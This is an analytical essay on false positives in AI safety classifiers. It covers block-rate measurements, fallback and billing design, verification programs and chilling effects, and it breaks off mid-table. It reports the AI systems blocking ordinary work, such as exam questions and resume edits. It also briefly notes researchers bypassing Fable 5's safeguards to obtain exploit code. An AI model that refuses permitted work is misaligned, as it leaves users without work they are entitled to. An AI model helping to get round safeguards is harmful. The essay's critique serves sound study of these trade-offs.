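Complaints about Anthropic's guard models began before Fable 5. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes more than 30 reports in April 2026 of blocks on seemingly harmless work, including structural biology and teaching material on cybersecurity. After Fable 5's launch, users reported blocks on editing a security architect's resume and on software for managing a laboratory. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz wrote that the word "cancer" was enough to trigger the safeguards. An Anthropic spokesperson conceded to Claburn that they were too strict.

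Complaints show that errors happen but not how often, because nobody counts the users who had no trouble. For *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an independent tester measured a rate directly by giving the model 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, 15 from each of eight subjects. The guard model blocked 43 of them, or 36%, while Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
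|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The guard model blocked four more questions in school biology than in virology. The tester concluded that it reacted more strongly to school biology, but a gap that small could easily be chance. The overall figure of 36% also depends on the choice of subjects, half of which were in biology, chemistry or medicine. The contrast between subjects is much more reliable. Although there were only 15 school biology questions, the guard model blocked all of them, which implies a true block rate of at least 82% for questions of this kind, at 95% confidence.

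Anthropic's rules at launch covered almost all biology, so the 15 blocks were correct under those rules, even though an exam question about giraffes can't help anyone build a weapon. The critics' strongest objection is to the rules themselves, because a company that restricts an entire science can report few errors while blocking many harmless questions.

Some critics object to the company deciding at all. The founder of Abliteration.ai, a service that helps people remove models' safeguards, told Claburn that people would not accept such control over information in the long run. He has a commercial interest in that view. But Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users already wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

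#### What "under 5% of sessions" means

Anthropic's launch figure, less than 5% of sessions on average, counts both correct and false triggers. It still allows a rough check on precision, the share of triggers that are correct. Suppose the guard models fire in 5% of 10 million sessions, or 500,000, and that 1 in 10,000 sessions is truly dangerous. At most 1,000 triggers can then be correct, which puts precision at 0.2% or lower, with at least 499 false triggers for each correct one. A company that considered a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false trigger could still defend this on average. Anthropic has not published a base rate for dangerous sessions, so the true ratio could be very different.

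The trigger rate also depends on what people ask, so a laboratory may see a much higher rate than a law firm. Customers can measure their own rate, but this is not always easy. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had answered.

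### Tightening in July, loosening in August

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that many could identify the same flaws and all could write the same code.

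If so, this miss gave attackers almost nothing new, and under the cost rule it would not justify a lower threshold. But Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of sales because of it. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it had a new guard model that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases and, as Anthropic acknowledged, flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A miss can harm a company much more than it harms the public, and users then get more false triggers than public safety requires.

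Soon afterward, Anthropic published its cybersecurity rules, which sort requests into four tiers:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, are always supposed to trigger a block.
- High-risk dual use, such as testing a company's defenses by breaking in, also triggers a block, because the guard model can't tell who has permission.
- Low-risk dual use, such as scanning public systems, often gets through, but the safety margin covers a large part of it.
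- Benign uses, such as debugging and analyzing logs, should get through, and Anthropic regards blocks on them as likely false positives.

Publishing the tiers lets outsiders tell whether a block was a mistake or the result of a policy they dislike. Under these rules, the extra blocks on debugging in July were mistakes, while a block on an authorized penetration test followed the policy, even if it frustrated the security professional who asked.

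In August, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards. It rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, produced new training examples and retrained the guard model. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could ask about lab results, symptoms and coursework with far fewer interruptions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted, so the guarded model remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

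If the new guard model still catches every request that its rules restrict, the 85% reduction means that at least 85 of every 100 earlier fallbacks were on requests that Anthropic now considers acceptable. Precision at launch was then at most 15% by the new rules. But Anthropic said only that the new version would still "generally trigger" on restricted content, so some of the reduction may have come from restricted requests that the new version misses.

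Retraining a guard model with better rules and examples can reduce both false blocks and missed dangerous requests. If Anthropic had only raised the threshold, the old model would have let through more dangerous requests along with the harmless ones. The success of the retraining supports the critics' complaint that most of the June blocks did little for safety. But the retraining took weeks, which supports Anthropic's claim that it would have had to delay the launch to include the better version.

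### Measuring the errors that remain

When Fable 5.1 followed in September, news reports disagreed about what had improved. Axios reported roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users, while ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reported a 60% reduction in false positives. If 70 of every 100 interventions had been false, removing 60 interventions, all of them false, would cut false positives by 86%, whereas cutting false positives by 60% would remove 42 interventions.

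Some of the improvement may have come from a looser policy rather than from correcting errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that the new model is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code. When a company permits something it used to restrict, the guard model triggers less often even if it is no more accurate.

In a better measurement, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related sessions from two older models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones, and checked how many of these each guard model blocked. Because every session in the sample was acceptable under the rules, the blocked share is the actual false positive rate for that kind of work. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5 but more than Claude Opus 5, for which Anthropic uses a narrower safety margin. The main weakness is that the language model that picked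 the sessions may misjudge the same borderline cases as the guard model. Having people check some of its choices would help.

Precision, the share of triggers that were right, takes less work to estimate. Reviewers can estimate it to within about five percentage points by reading 400 randomly chosen triggers.

Misses are much harder to count. In the example of 10 million conversations, the guard model misses 50, so a reviewer reading conversations it left alone would find about one in 200,000. Companies therefore have to estimate misses with simulated attacks, which cover only methods the testers thought of. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's guard models caught essentially everything in its own set of harmful cybersecurity examples. Once a guard model does that well, the company can no longer use the set to tell whether a higher threshold would let more attacks through, and it needs harder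 examples before it can safely reduce false triggers any further.

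## Choosing what happens when a guard model fires

Some of a guard model's triggers will be false, however well a company tunes it. A false trigger might delay the user by a few seconds or make them lose their account, depending on how the system responds. Responses harsher than a refusal also prevent less misuse than they seem to, because a refusal already withholds the dangerous answer.

### What each response costs and prevents

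| Response | What a wrongly flagged person loses | What a malicious person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A moment, and perhaps the confidence to ask again | Get the answer, unless the model also refuses |
| Fallback | Some quality in the answer | Get a weaker model's answer |
| Pause | Time, and any work that was running unattended | Make another request at once |
| Closed thread | The context built up in that conversation | Start a new conversation |
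| Timed block | All use of the service for a while | Wait |
| Ban | The account and whatever depends on it | Look for another service |

Every response in the table except the warning withholds the stronger model's answer, so a heavier response is worth the extra disruption only if it prevents later attempts. Closing the thread prevents few, because a malicious person can open a new conversation within seconds and has often put little work into the old one. But someone wrongly flagged three hours into a programming project may have to explain everything again. Closing the thread is therefore usually a poor choice for a guard model, except in purely abusive chats.

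Timed blocks and bans do more to stop persistent attackers, but some attackers may not need the service. The security researcher Tim Becker argued that real attackers use models they host themselves, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). This argument is weaker for a model like Fable 5, which outsiders cannot run on their own machines.

The harm to innocent people also depends on the guard model's precision, the share *P* of its triggers that are correct. For each correct trigger, there are (1 − *P*)/*P* false ones. The next table multiplies that number by the time a person might lose to each false trigger: 5 minutes for a fallback, an hour for a closed thread and 40 hours for a ban. These times are illustrative.

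| Response | Cost per correct trigger at 2% precision | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 4 hours | 5 minutes | about 30 seconds |
| Closed thread | 49 hours | 1 hour | 7 minutes |
| Ban | 1,960 hours | 40 hours | 4.4 hours |

At 2% precision, innocent people together lose about four hours to fallbacks for each malicious person stopped, which is easy to justify if the danger is a biological weapon. With bans, they lose about a working year. Because the company could have used the fallback instead, it has to show that the ban prevents much more harm.

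### How Fable's fallback works

Anthropic now uses different fallback models for different subjects. In its apps, the process has four steps:

1. A classifier flags the user's request or something else the model has read.
2. The app reruns the request on an Opus model in the same conversation. Requests about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8. Requests about biology, chemistry or the development of frontier language models go to Opus 5.
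3. The user sees a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.
4. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back.

When automatic switching is off, the conversation pauses at the second step instead. If the Opus model's safeguards also block the request, the user gets no answer from either model.

Falling back to a weaker model protects the public only if that model can do less harm. In August, Anthropic explained that Opus 5 can't help a malicious user with biology as much as Fable 5 can. The same reasoning applies to Opus 5.5, which is more capable than Opus 5 and, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, falls back to it on biology that could serve good or harmful ends. Opus 5 has no biology fallback because it is less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that worry Anthropic.

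#### Requests with no fallback

Anthropic blocks attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning and doesn't offer a fallback model. It classes them as distillation, which means training a model on another model's output to copy its abilities. Sending these requests to Opus would probably not help, because its reasoning is worth copying too. Users can still ask Claude to explain an answer. But according to Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, a developer can trigger the block innocently, for example by asking the model to fill in a "reasoning" field in its output.

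Companies that use Claude can also add their own policy checks. Anthropic explains that if such a check denies a request in Claude Code, the program doesn't try another model, because the problem is the request's content, not the model's abilities. For example, if a company doesn't want its staff to send customer records to an AI system, switching to a weaker model doesn't help.

#### The default for developers

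Developers who use Claude through the API, the interface that lets other software use the model, get a refusal by default and have to turn on fallback. They can then let Anthropic choose the fallback model or, for most models, name up to three themselves.

A developer can easily overlook these refusals because the API returns a success code, and software that checks only for errors will not detect the missing answer. Even when fallback is turned on, the refusal stands if the weaker model is overloaded. The developer also has to set up fallback separately for any calls that a tool makes to Claude. The same false trigger might therefore give someone in Anthropic's app a slightly worse answer and leave a customer of another company's app with a blank screen.

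#### Why the notice matters

If users aren't notified, they can't tell a false trigger from a model that has become worse at the task. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, reported that Claude Code silently switched to Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 launched. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded that Anthropic had planned to weaken answers to requests about frontier AI development without telling users, but apologized after an outcry and adopted a visible fallback.

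An attacker who sees a notice also learns that the system has caught the request. This helps the attacker somewhat, but without a notice, every wrongly flagged user gets a bad answer with no explanation. When most triggers are false, showing the notice is clearly better.

OpenAI has switched flagged requests to both more capable and less capable models. In September 2025 it said ChatGPT would send some conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model, which OpenAI expected to respond more carefully. When it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it sent requests that looked like cyberattacks to the older GPT-5.2. Google's Gemini API works more like Anthropic's default for developers, because a blocked prompt returns a reason code and no answer.

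### How one false trigger can disable a session

A chat model does not remember earlier turns on its own, so the app resends the whole conversation with each new message, and the guard model rereads it. A flagged passage can therefore keep causing blocks even when the new message is harmless.

After a fallback, Anthropic's API sends later turns of the same conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. Anthropic's guide says this avoids paying for attempts that would "predictably be declined again on every turn." It also spares the user repeated refusals, but one false trigger can leave them with the weaker model for the rest of a working session.

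#### What users reported in 2026

Without a fallback, the session can become unusable. In early April, Becker tried to resume several Claude Code sessions about writing exploits, and each one returned the same error. PiunikaWeb reported that even a simple follow-up could fail if the guard model flagged something earlier in the conversation, so researchers had to start over.

*Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (yurukusa, 2026) collects similar complaints from Claude Code's public issue tracker. They came from people installing software on their own circuit boards, checking their own servers and securing their own programs. In one case, a command had printed a 17,000-line blocklist into the session. After the first block, even "ok" could trigger another. yurukusa, a developer, sells a monthly digest about such faults and so has a financial interest in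 them, but Anthropic's guide confirms that blocks tend to repeat.

Reports about Claude Opus 4.7, released that month, show what people can lose:

- One user of Cursor, a code editor, had asked the model to repair more than 160 wrongly encoded files. The block came as the repairs began, according to the forum thread *Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) Usage Policy Violations*.
- In *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, another user reported a block on every action in an internal software project. Opus 4.6 had worked on it for weeks without trouble, but the user could not switch back.
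- The author of flyingpenguin's *Claude Opus 4.7 Chokes, Ignores Memory and Burns Tokens* uploaded an antislavery cartoon from 1840 after a question about the history of cognitive decline. The chat paused, and the only way to continue was with a weaker model, Sonnet.

These accounts give only the users' side, and none shows which text caused the block. But a reply in another Cursor thread, *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, blamed Anthropic's filters and described many false positives on legitimate code. Yurukusa, citing The Register, says public complaints about Claude Code rose from two or three a month in mid-2025 to more than 30 in April 2026. Use of the program may also have grown in that time, so the error rate may not have risen tenfold.

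#### Why a new session may not help

Yurukusa first explained the blocks as a buildup of security terms over a session, until a harmless message pushes the score over the threshold. That fits the circuit board and blocklist cases, but not some of the reports from June. In *Claude Code keeps blocking you with a "Usage Policy violation"*, yurukusa describes blocks on routine edits and on "hi", and concludes that the user's wording was not the cause.

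The guard model may instead have flagged text that the program sends with every request, which included Claude Code's standing instructions and descriptions of its tools. Mike Famulare, the scientist whose sessions triggered a fallback at "Hello", reached this conclusion after the fallback occurred in six sessions in a row, according to Hyrax. Starting a new session removes the old conversation but not those instructions, so the company has to correct this kind of error.

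#### How much a repeated trigger costs

Suppose a guard model wrongly fires on 0.05% of acceptable messages and a session has 100 messages. If each error affected only one message, a user would lose 0.05 messages per session on average. If an error instead blocks every later message too, the expected loss is

*n* − [(1 − *f*) + (1 − *f*)² + … + (1 − *f*)ⁿ] ≈ *fn*²/2,

where *f* is the false positive rate and *n* the number of messages. That gives about 2.5 messages per session, or 50 times as many. In a session three times as long, the loss is nearly nine times larger, at 21.5 messages. Starting over limits the loss, but the user has to rebuild the context.

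When a guard model fires, the company could let the user return to the point just before the flagged material and keep everything earlier. This is better than having the guard model ignore text it has already read, because a harmful request can be spread over several messages. The company could also run a slower, more careful check on the flagged passage. If that check clears the passage, the guard model could still read it for context but no longer fire on it alone.

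A retry helps only if the error was random. When a content filter stops a response very early, Anthropic's Claude Code resends the request once before showing an error. This may rescue some innocent requests with little inconvenience to the user, but it also gives an attacker another chance. If the filter catches 95% of attacks and its errors are independent, one retry raises the attacker's chance of success from 5% to 9.75%. An automatic retry therefore makes more sense for minor harms than for weapons.

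### Responses that grow with repetition

Auren's model can impose timeouts that apply to all of a user's chats. Ensign and colleagues write that these timeouts get longer after repeated or very serious offenses and can end in a permanent ban. They suggest that a service could also start with a timeout in a single chat and later extend it to the whole account. They were writing about exit tools, but a company could use the same approaches with a guard model.

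The main advantage of lengthening the wait with each trigger is that one mistake delays a user only briefly, while long waits fall mostly on people who keep trying after being blocked. Suppose the first trigger blocks the user for one minute and each later trigger doubles the wait. Someone with a single false trigger waits one minute, and an attacker caught 13 times waits 8,191 minutes in total, or nearly six days.

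But some innocent people trigger the guard model repeatedly because of their work. A chemist with ten false triggers would wait 1,023 minutes in total, or about 17 hours. Timeouts that lengthen automatically suit abuse better than technical subjects, since a chemist can't stop asking about chemistry the way an abusive user can stop being abusive. The trigger count should reset after a quiet period, and overturned blocks should not count.

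Ensign and colleagues also propose letting a model stay silent without closing the thread. The model can start replying again if the user calms down or changes the subject, so the user keeps the conversation and doesn't have to wait for a fixed period. However, silence is easy to mistake for a technical fault, as it was when Bing answered a reporter with blank messages, and a person in distress might take it as rejection. The app should therefore display a short notice that the model has not replied to this message and that the user can continue with something else.

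When a guard model fires, the system can withhold that one answer and judge the next request on its merits. This would be a good default for most flagged requests that have no fallback. It works only if the withheld request doesn't keep triggering the guard model on later turns.

### Matching the response to the evidence

While a guard model's precision is low or unknown, it should trigger only responses that the user can easily reverse. A visible fallback is easy to reverse if the user can switch back and the guard model doesn't immediately fire again. A pause is easy to reverse in an ordinary chat, but less so when a program is working overnight and nobody is there to restart it. Closing a thread is easy to reverse only if the user can keep the text and continue from an earlier point.

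The company should measure precision separately for each group of people a response affects. A guard model might be right in 90% of its triggers overall but wrong in most of those in conversations with biologists.

A person should review the case before any irreversible response, such as a permanent ban or the deletion of a conversation. Counting triggers is no substitute for this review. Suppose a service bans anyone with five triggers in a month, and two innocent users each ask 40 questions in that time. If errors are independent, a user with false triggers on 0.5% of questions has about a 2 in a million chance of a ban. A chemist with false triggers on 26% of questions, the rate Sharma and colleagues found for an early guard model on graduate-level science, has about a 99% chance.

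Anthropic lists repeated policy violations as one reason for a ban, so it matters whether a person has confirmed them. Its warnings to API customers depend on how much violating behavior it detects across the whole account. A company with thousands of users could reach a fixed number of false triggers just because of its size, so any limit on triggers should account for how many requests the customer sends.

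Reviewing every trigger would take too long on a large service. In the earlier example of 10 million conversations, a guard model with a false positive rate of 0.05% fires about 5,950 times. At five minutes each, reading them all would take about 500 hours. Reviewers can instead read only the cases where the company is considering an irreversible response, plus a random sample of the rest to measure precision.

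The company can suspend an account before a reviewer has looked at it if the danger is too urgent to wait, for example when the account appears to be running an attack. It must keep the user's data and set a deadline for the review. If no one has confirmed the violation by then, the account should reopen automatically.

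## Working out who pays for a false trigger

When a company reopens an account it suspended by mistake, the owner gets the account back but not the lost days of work. Most false triggers do far less damage, but the user still bears most of the loss. The company decides how much of the loss it shares, for example by choosing whether to charge for a request it refused to answer.

### The costs and who carries them

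| Cost | Who carries it | Can the company make up for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost time and work | The user | Partly, by keeping the conversation usable |
| The charge for the blocked request | The user, or the developer whose app sent it | Yes, with a refund |
| A weaker answer | The user | Partly, by rerunning the request later |
| Suspicion | The user, and sometimes an employer | Rarely |
| Support and engineering | Developers and the AI company | Yes, with payments or better tools |
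| Delayed research or security work | The public | No |

Suspicion is hard to measure, but the wording of a notice affects it. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a developer guide on Anthropic's site, includes a sample notice telling the user that the request triggered restrictions on "violative cyber content". The sample in Anthropic's current guide tells the user that the request "could enable cyber harm". The newer wording is fairer because it describes what someone could do with the answer and doesn't imply that the user broke a rule. An employee might still find the notice awkward if a manager reads it in the logs.

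Developers who build apps on Claude have to detect refusals and set up fallback themselves, which takes engineering time. Blocked requests also count against a customer's rate limit, the cap on how much it can use a model in a given time, so one person's false triggers can slow the app down for its other users.

Until recently, an app's other users also risked losing access because of one person. In October 2026, Anthropic introduced user profiles, which let developers tell Anthropic which end customer each request is for (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). Anthropic can then restrict that customer instead of the developer's whole organization. A mistaken restriction then does much less damage, although developers have to let Anthropic tell their customers apart.

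Misses harm the public, which is why guard models exist. False triggers can also harm the public. If a guard model blocks someone who is fixing a flaw in hospital software, the hospital stays exposed for longer and an attacker may find the flaw before it is fixed.

### How Anthropic bills blocked requests

Around the start of June 2026, Anthropic stopped charging API customers for requests that ended in a refusal before Claude had produced any output (Anthropic, 2026). On 24 September, it resumed charging for these early refusals in three categories: biology, frontier AI development, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, which it treats as distillation. Early refusals in all other categories, including cybersecurity, stayed free.

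When a guard model cuts off an answer partway, Anthropic charges for the input and for the output up to that point, whatever the category. If an app waits for complete answers and the fallback model takes over, the customer still pays for the first model's partial text but never sees it.

The fallback answer is charged separately at the fallback model's rates. Moving a long conversation to a second model would normally be expensive because each model has its own cache of the text it has already processed. Anthropic charges much less when a model rereads text from its cache, but the fallback model would have to process the whole conversation from scratch. Anthropic gives a credit that removes this extra cost.

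Anthropic's apps and its built-in fallback apply the credit automatically. Developers who write their own retry code can lose it. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, the credit expires five minutes after the refusal, and the retry must match the original request in everything that shapes the prompt. Requests sent in batches for later processing get no credit.

### One invoice

Suppose a biologist's conversation with Claude Fable 5.2 has 200,000 tokens in the cache. The biologist asks a 2,000-token question, a guard model wrongly blocks it before Fable produces any output, and Claude Opus 5 answers in 3,000 tokens. The table uses the Fable rates in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and the Opus rates in its *Pricing*.

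| Item | Tokens | Price per million | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable rereads the conversation | 200,000 | $0.20 | $0.040 |
| Fable reads the new question | 2,000 | $8 | $0.016 |
| Opus reads the conversation, with the credit | 200,000 | $0.50 | $0.100 |
| Opus reads the new question | 2,000 | $5 | $0.010 |
| Opus writes the answer | 3,000 | $25 | $0.075 |
| Total | | | $0.241 |

If Fable had given an answer of the same length, the biologist would have paid $0.176. The false trigger adds 6.5 cents, or 37%, and the answer comes from a weaker model. If the block had been for cybersecurity, the first two charges would not apply.

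The credit matters more than the charge for the block. Without it, processing the 200,000 tokens with Opus would cost $1.25 instead of $0.10, because they would be billed at the cache-write rate of $6.25 per million tokens. A developer whose retry code waits six minutes would lose the $1.15 difference, almost 18 times what the false trigger otherwise cost.

The charge for the block is larger when the text is new. If the biologist had asked the same question about a newly uploaded 200,000-token file, with nothing in the cache, the blocked attempt would have cost $1.62. The total with the fallback answer would have been $2.70, compared with $1.74 for an answer from Fable. A customer without fallback would have paid the $1.62 and got no answer.

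These sums are small compared with the value of the lost time. If the biologist's time is worth $60 an hour and the block wastes five minutes, the lost time is worth $5, about 77 times the extra 6.5 cents in the first invoice. Refunding every blocked request would leave most of the harm in place. The charge matters more because it lets the company earn money from some of its mistakes.

### Whether deterrence justifies the charge

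Anthropic gives two reasons for charging for blocked requests. The charges are meant "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards," according to its help page, and they apply only in the categories where Anthropic makes the fewest mistakes. The first reason is somewhat persuasive, because if blocked requests are free, an attacker can test thousands of disguised requests and pay only for those that succeed.

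But the charge is low, at 1.6 cents for a blocked 2,000-token request. The hired attackers in Cunningham and colleagues' tests needed about 198,000 queries to find one serious weakness in the newest system. Even if the system had blocked every query, the charges would have totaled about $3,200. The attackers also spent roughly 1,700 hours, which comes to $85,000 at $50 an hour, so a group that can pay for that labor can easily afford the charges.

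Automated attacks differ because they need little labor. Ten million blocked requests of the same size would cost $160,000, which is enough to discourage some attackers, but not one with a stolen API key. The effect on distillation is probably smaller. A company copying Claude has to buy a huge number of answers, and each 3,000-token answer costs 12 cents in output alone, so blocked requests add little to its bill unless most of its requests fail.

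Anthropic's second reason depends on what "fewest mistakes" means. Its help page refers to the lowest false positive "rates," while its developer guide and release notes refer to low "volumes" of false positives, which can be very different. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 concerns the design of AI chips, all of these requests are innocent, and a guard model blocks half of them. The volume of false triggers is then low, at 0.05% of all traffic, but the engineers who send these requests have half of them blocked.

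Frontier AI development may be a case of this kind. In June, Fortune reported Anthropic's estimate that its restrictions there would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. False triggers can't exceed that share, but the volume would be this low even if every block were a mistake. An Anthropic spokesperson warned then that users might see more false positives while the company refined these classifiers. By September, Anthropic considered the category accurate enough to charge for.

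In biology, blocking a vaccine researcher still counts as correct under Anthropic's rules, so the false positive rate can be very low even when most of the people blocked have done nothing harmful.

Even if the false positive rate really is low, attackers may not pay most of the charges. In the earlier example of 10 million conversations, a guard model with a false positive rate of 0.05% wrongly stopped about five people for each one it rightly stopped, and all of them would be charged. Attackers who keep trying would pay a larger share, but a first block is weak evidence that the user is an attacker.

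Deterrence justifies charging for blocks in bulk, but there is little reason to charge anyone for the first few. A free allowance would keep most of the deterrent and spare most innocent users. If the first 100 early blocks each month were free, a chemist who asked 40 questions and got false triggers on 26% of them would have about ten blocks and pay nothing. An attacker with 198,000 blocks would have to pay for all but 100 of them or spread the work over 1,980 accounts.

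### Biologists and security researchers

False triggers fall heavily on people whose work resembles what the guard model is meant to detect. If biologists are 1% of users and 10% of their requests cause false triggers, compared with 0.05% of everyone else's, biologists receive two-thirds of all false triggers.

Anthropic tells security users to expect high fallback rates too, but because it makes more mistakes in their field, it doesn't charge them for early blocks. Oddly, it does charge biologists, even though it blocks much of their legitimate work on purpose.

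Biologists can lose access to Fable, the better model, even when a grant covers their usage. When Anthropic expanded its support for scientists in August, it offered up to $50,000 in credits per project but limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus-class models, while a physics lab with the same grant could use Fable. Anthropic has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program that lets these researchers apply for looser safeguards.

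#### The cost of proof

A guard model can't determine from a request whether a penetration test is authorized, but the tester can prove this to the company through a verification program. One successful application may prevent hundreds of later blocks. This is a good reason to have such programs, but they also make innocent users responsible for resolving the company's uncertainty.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026, sets out three levels of access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models:

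| Level | Who can apply | What they have to show | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organizations | Identity or business registration, and a description of the security work | Two days |
| Red Team | Organizations | Strict security controls, background checks, and evidence such as certifications or a redacted test report | Two weeks, though reviews were taking longer |
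| Specialized | Organizations that test critical systems | Further controls, and authority to test those systems | None |

A large security firm can probably assemble this evidence in an afternoon. A freelance tester can't get Red Team access, even with a client's written permission. A small testing firm with no industry accreditation or similar proof must have been registered as a business for at least a year and have two certified testers. A firm that wants to use its access for clients needs a separate approval for each service.

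Verification also requires users to give up some privacy. Individual applicants have to show a government photo ID and may have to take a selfie. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds these images for Anthropic, which can view them when it needs to. The program requires most participants to let Anthropic retain their data. People who pass verification may still have permitted work blocked while Anthropic refines its safeguards.

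Many people with a moderate problem will decide that applying isn't worth it. If an application takes five hours and each false trigger wastes five minutes, the applicant has to avoid 60 false triggers to break even. Someone who gets two a month would need two and a half years. Anthropic shortens the wait for some applicants by giving them a lower level of access while it reviews their request for a higher one.

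OpenAI asks biologists for similar proof. Its trusted access program requires applicants to verify their identity and affiliation, and OpenAI expects their research purpose to match their institution's mission, but an independent biologist has no institution to name. In describing its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work, but the program is open only to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company.

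Companies could take on more of this burden by letting accredited universities vouch for their staff, accepting a client's signed authorization from a freelancer, and not charging applicants for blocks while a review is pending. Impostors could forge the university and client documents, so these measures best suit the lower levels of access.

### Errors by dialect, language and identity

A guard model can also make more mistakes with some groups because of how they write. The best-known evidence comes from a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues of classifiers trained on tweets that people had labeled for hate speech or offensive language. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to classify a tweet as offensive if it was in African American English. Much of the problem came from the labels. People were less likely to label a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect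 it was probably in.

Words about identity can cause the same kind of error. In 2018, Google researchers led by Lucas Dixon reported that a toxicity classifier gave high scores to harmless sentences containing words such as "gay". Those words appeared unusually often in the abusive comments in its training data, so the classifier treated the words themselves as signs of abuse.

These findings probably apply most directly to systems that react to tone, such as an exit tool or a guard model that detects abuse. A model that misclassifies a dialect as hostile could end conversations with friendly users. Tone should matter less for guard models that screen for weapons content, because their developers label examples by written rules on content, but these models could still have more false triggers in languages with few harmless examples in the training data.

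The false positive rates that Anthropic published for its constitutional classifiers are averages over traffic or over sets of exam questions, so they don't show whether some groups of users are wrongly blocked more often than others. A company could test this by writing harmless questions, having native speakers produce versions in several languages and dialects, and comparing how often the guard model blocks each version. It would need about 2,300 questions in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1% and 2%. If the rates differ, a single threshold blocks more harmless questions from one group, and the company should first retrain the guard model with better examples from that group.

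### Whether people start to hold back

Invoices and error rates don't include the harm from a chilling effect, because the person never sends the request. In a 2016 study, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney looked for a chilling effect on Wikipedia by comparing traffic to terrorism-related articles before and after June 2013, when news reports revealed mass online surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Traffic to these articles dropped immediately, and the long-term trend also changed. Page views can't show why any one reader stayed away, but the timing of the drop and the subjects of the articles are consistent with fear of surveillance.

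Social media research shows what people do after moderators remove a post. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, analyzed almost 11.8 million moderation events involving 9.3 million Reddit users from 2021 to 2025. They compared removals by bots, by moderators using personal accounts, and by moderators using a shared team account.

The researchers assigned each user a probability of self-censorship based on how much the user's posting had changed. That probability reached 50% when posting fell to roughly a sixth of its earlier level. By this measure, self-censorship was lowest after removals by bots and highest after removals by team accounts. Users also complied most with bots, meaning they kept posting and rarely had more posts removed. Zhou and colleagues think team accounts drive people away by being impersonal.

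This is mildly reassuring for guard models, which are also automated. But the study didn't assign removals at random, so bots may have handled different cases than people did. Its posting measure can't distinguish someone who is afraid to post from someone who has lost interest. The study also doesn't separate correct removals from mistaken ones, and people who broke no rule may react quite differently from those who did.

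#### What transfers to private chats

Penney's study is closer to the chatbot case than the Reddit study is, because people read Wikipedia privately and use it to learn about sensitive subjects. Someone who avoided an article on terrorism in 2013 might now avoid asking Claude about a virus. Fable users also have some reason to feel watched, since Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. But Wikipedia never blocked anyone, and fear of a government may be much stronger than fear of a company's classifier.

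*Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025) mathematically models a platform with a political majority and minority, where moderators remove toxic posts without regard to politics. Once the toxic posts are gone, more people see the civil ones. Majority writers then get more approval, but minority writers get more hostility, so they may post less even though nobody removes their posts. This effect depends on an audience, so it doesn't transfer to a private chat. The model is still a warning that an equal error rate doesn't guarantee an equal effect.

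Losses in a private chat are also harder to see. Other users and researchers can notice when someone stops posting on Reddit, but when someone stops asking a chatbot about symptoms, the company's only evidence is that the questions stop. If the biologists with the most false triggers leave, the company's false positive rate falls, which makes the guard model look better even though it is no more accurate.

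Anthropic has data that could help measure this. It updated Fable 5's biology classifier in its own apps and API on 6 August 2026 and said that Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud platforms would follow. Researchers could compare the number of biology questions on services with the new classifier and on those still waiting for it. A larger rise where false triggers had fallen would suggest that people had been holding back. Some would have stayed away because the product was useless to them rather than out of fear, so the researchers would also need to survey users.

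A company could run a cleaner test by varying the notice people see after a low-risk false trigger. One group would see a plain notice that the model had switched, and another would see the same notice with a sentence explaining that the switch does not imply wrongdoing. If the second group then asked more questions on the same subject than the first, the difference would directly measure how much the implied suspicion had deterred people.

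### Ways to divide the cost

A company can make users pay for blocked requests, refund them, or pay compensation for each error. Anthropic has already used the first two.

| Rule | Effect on innocent users | Effect on attackers | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
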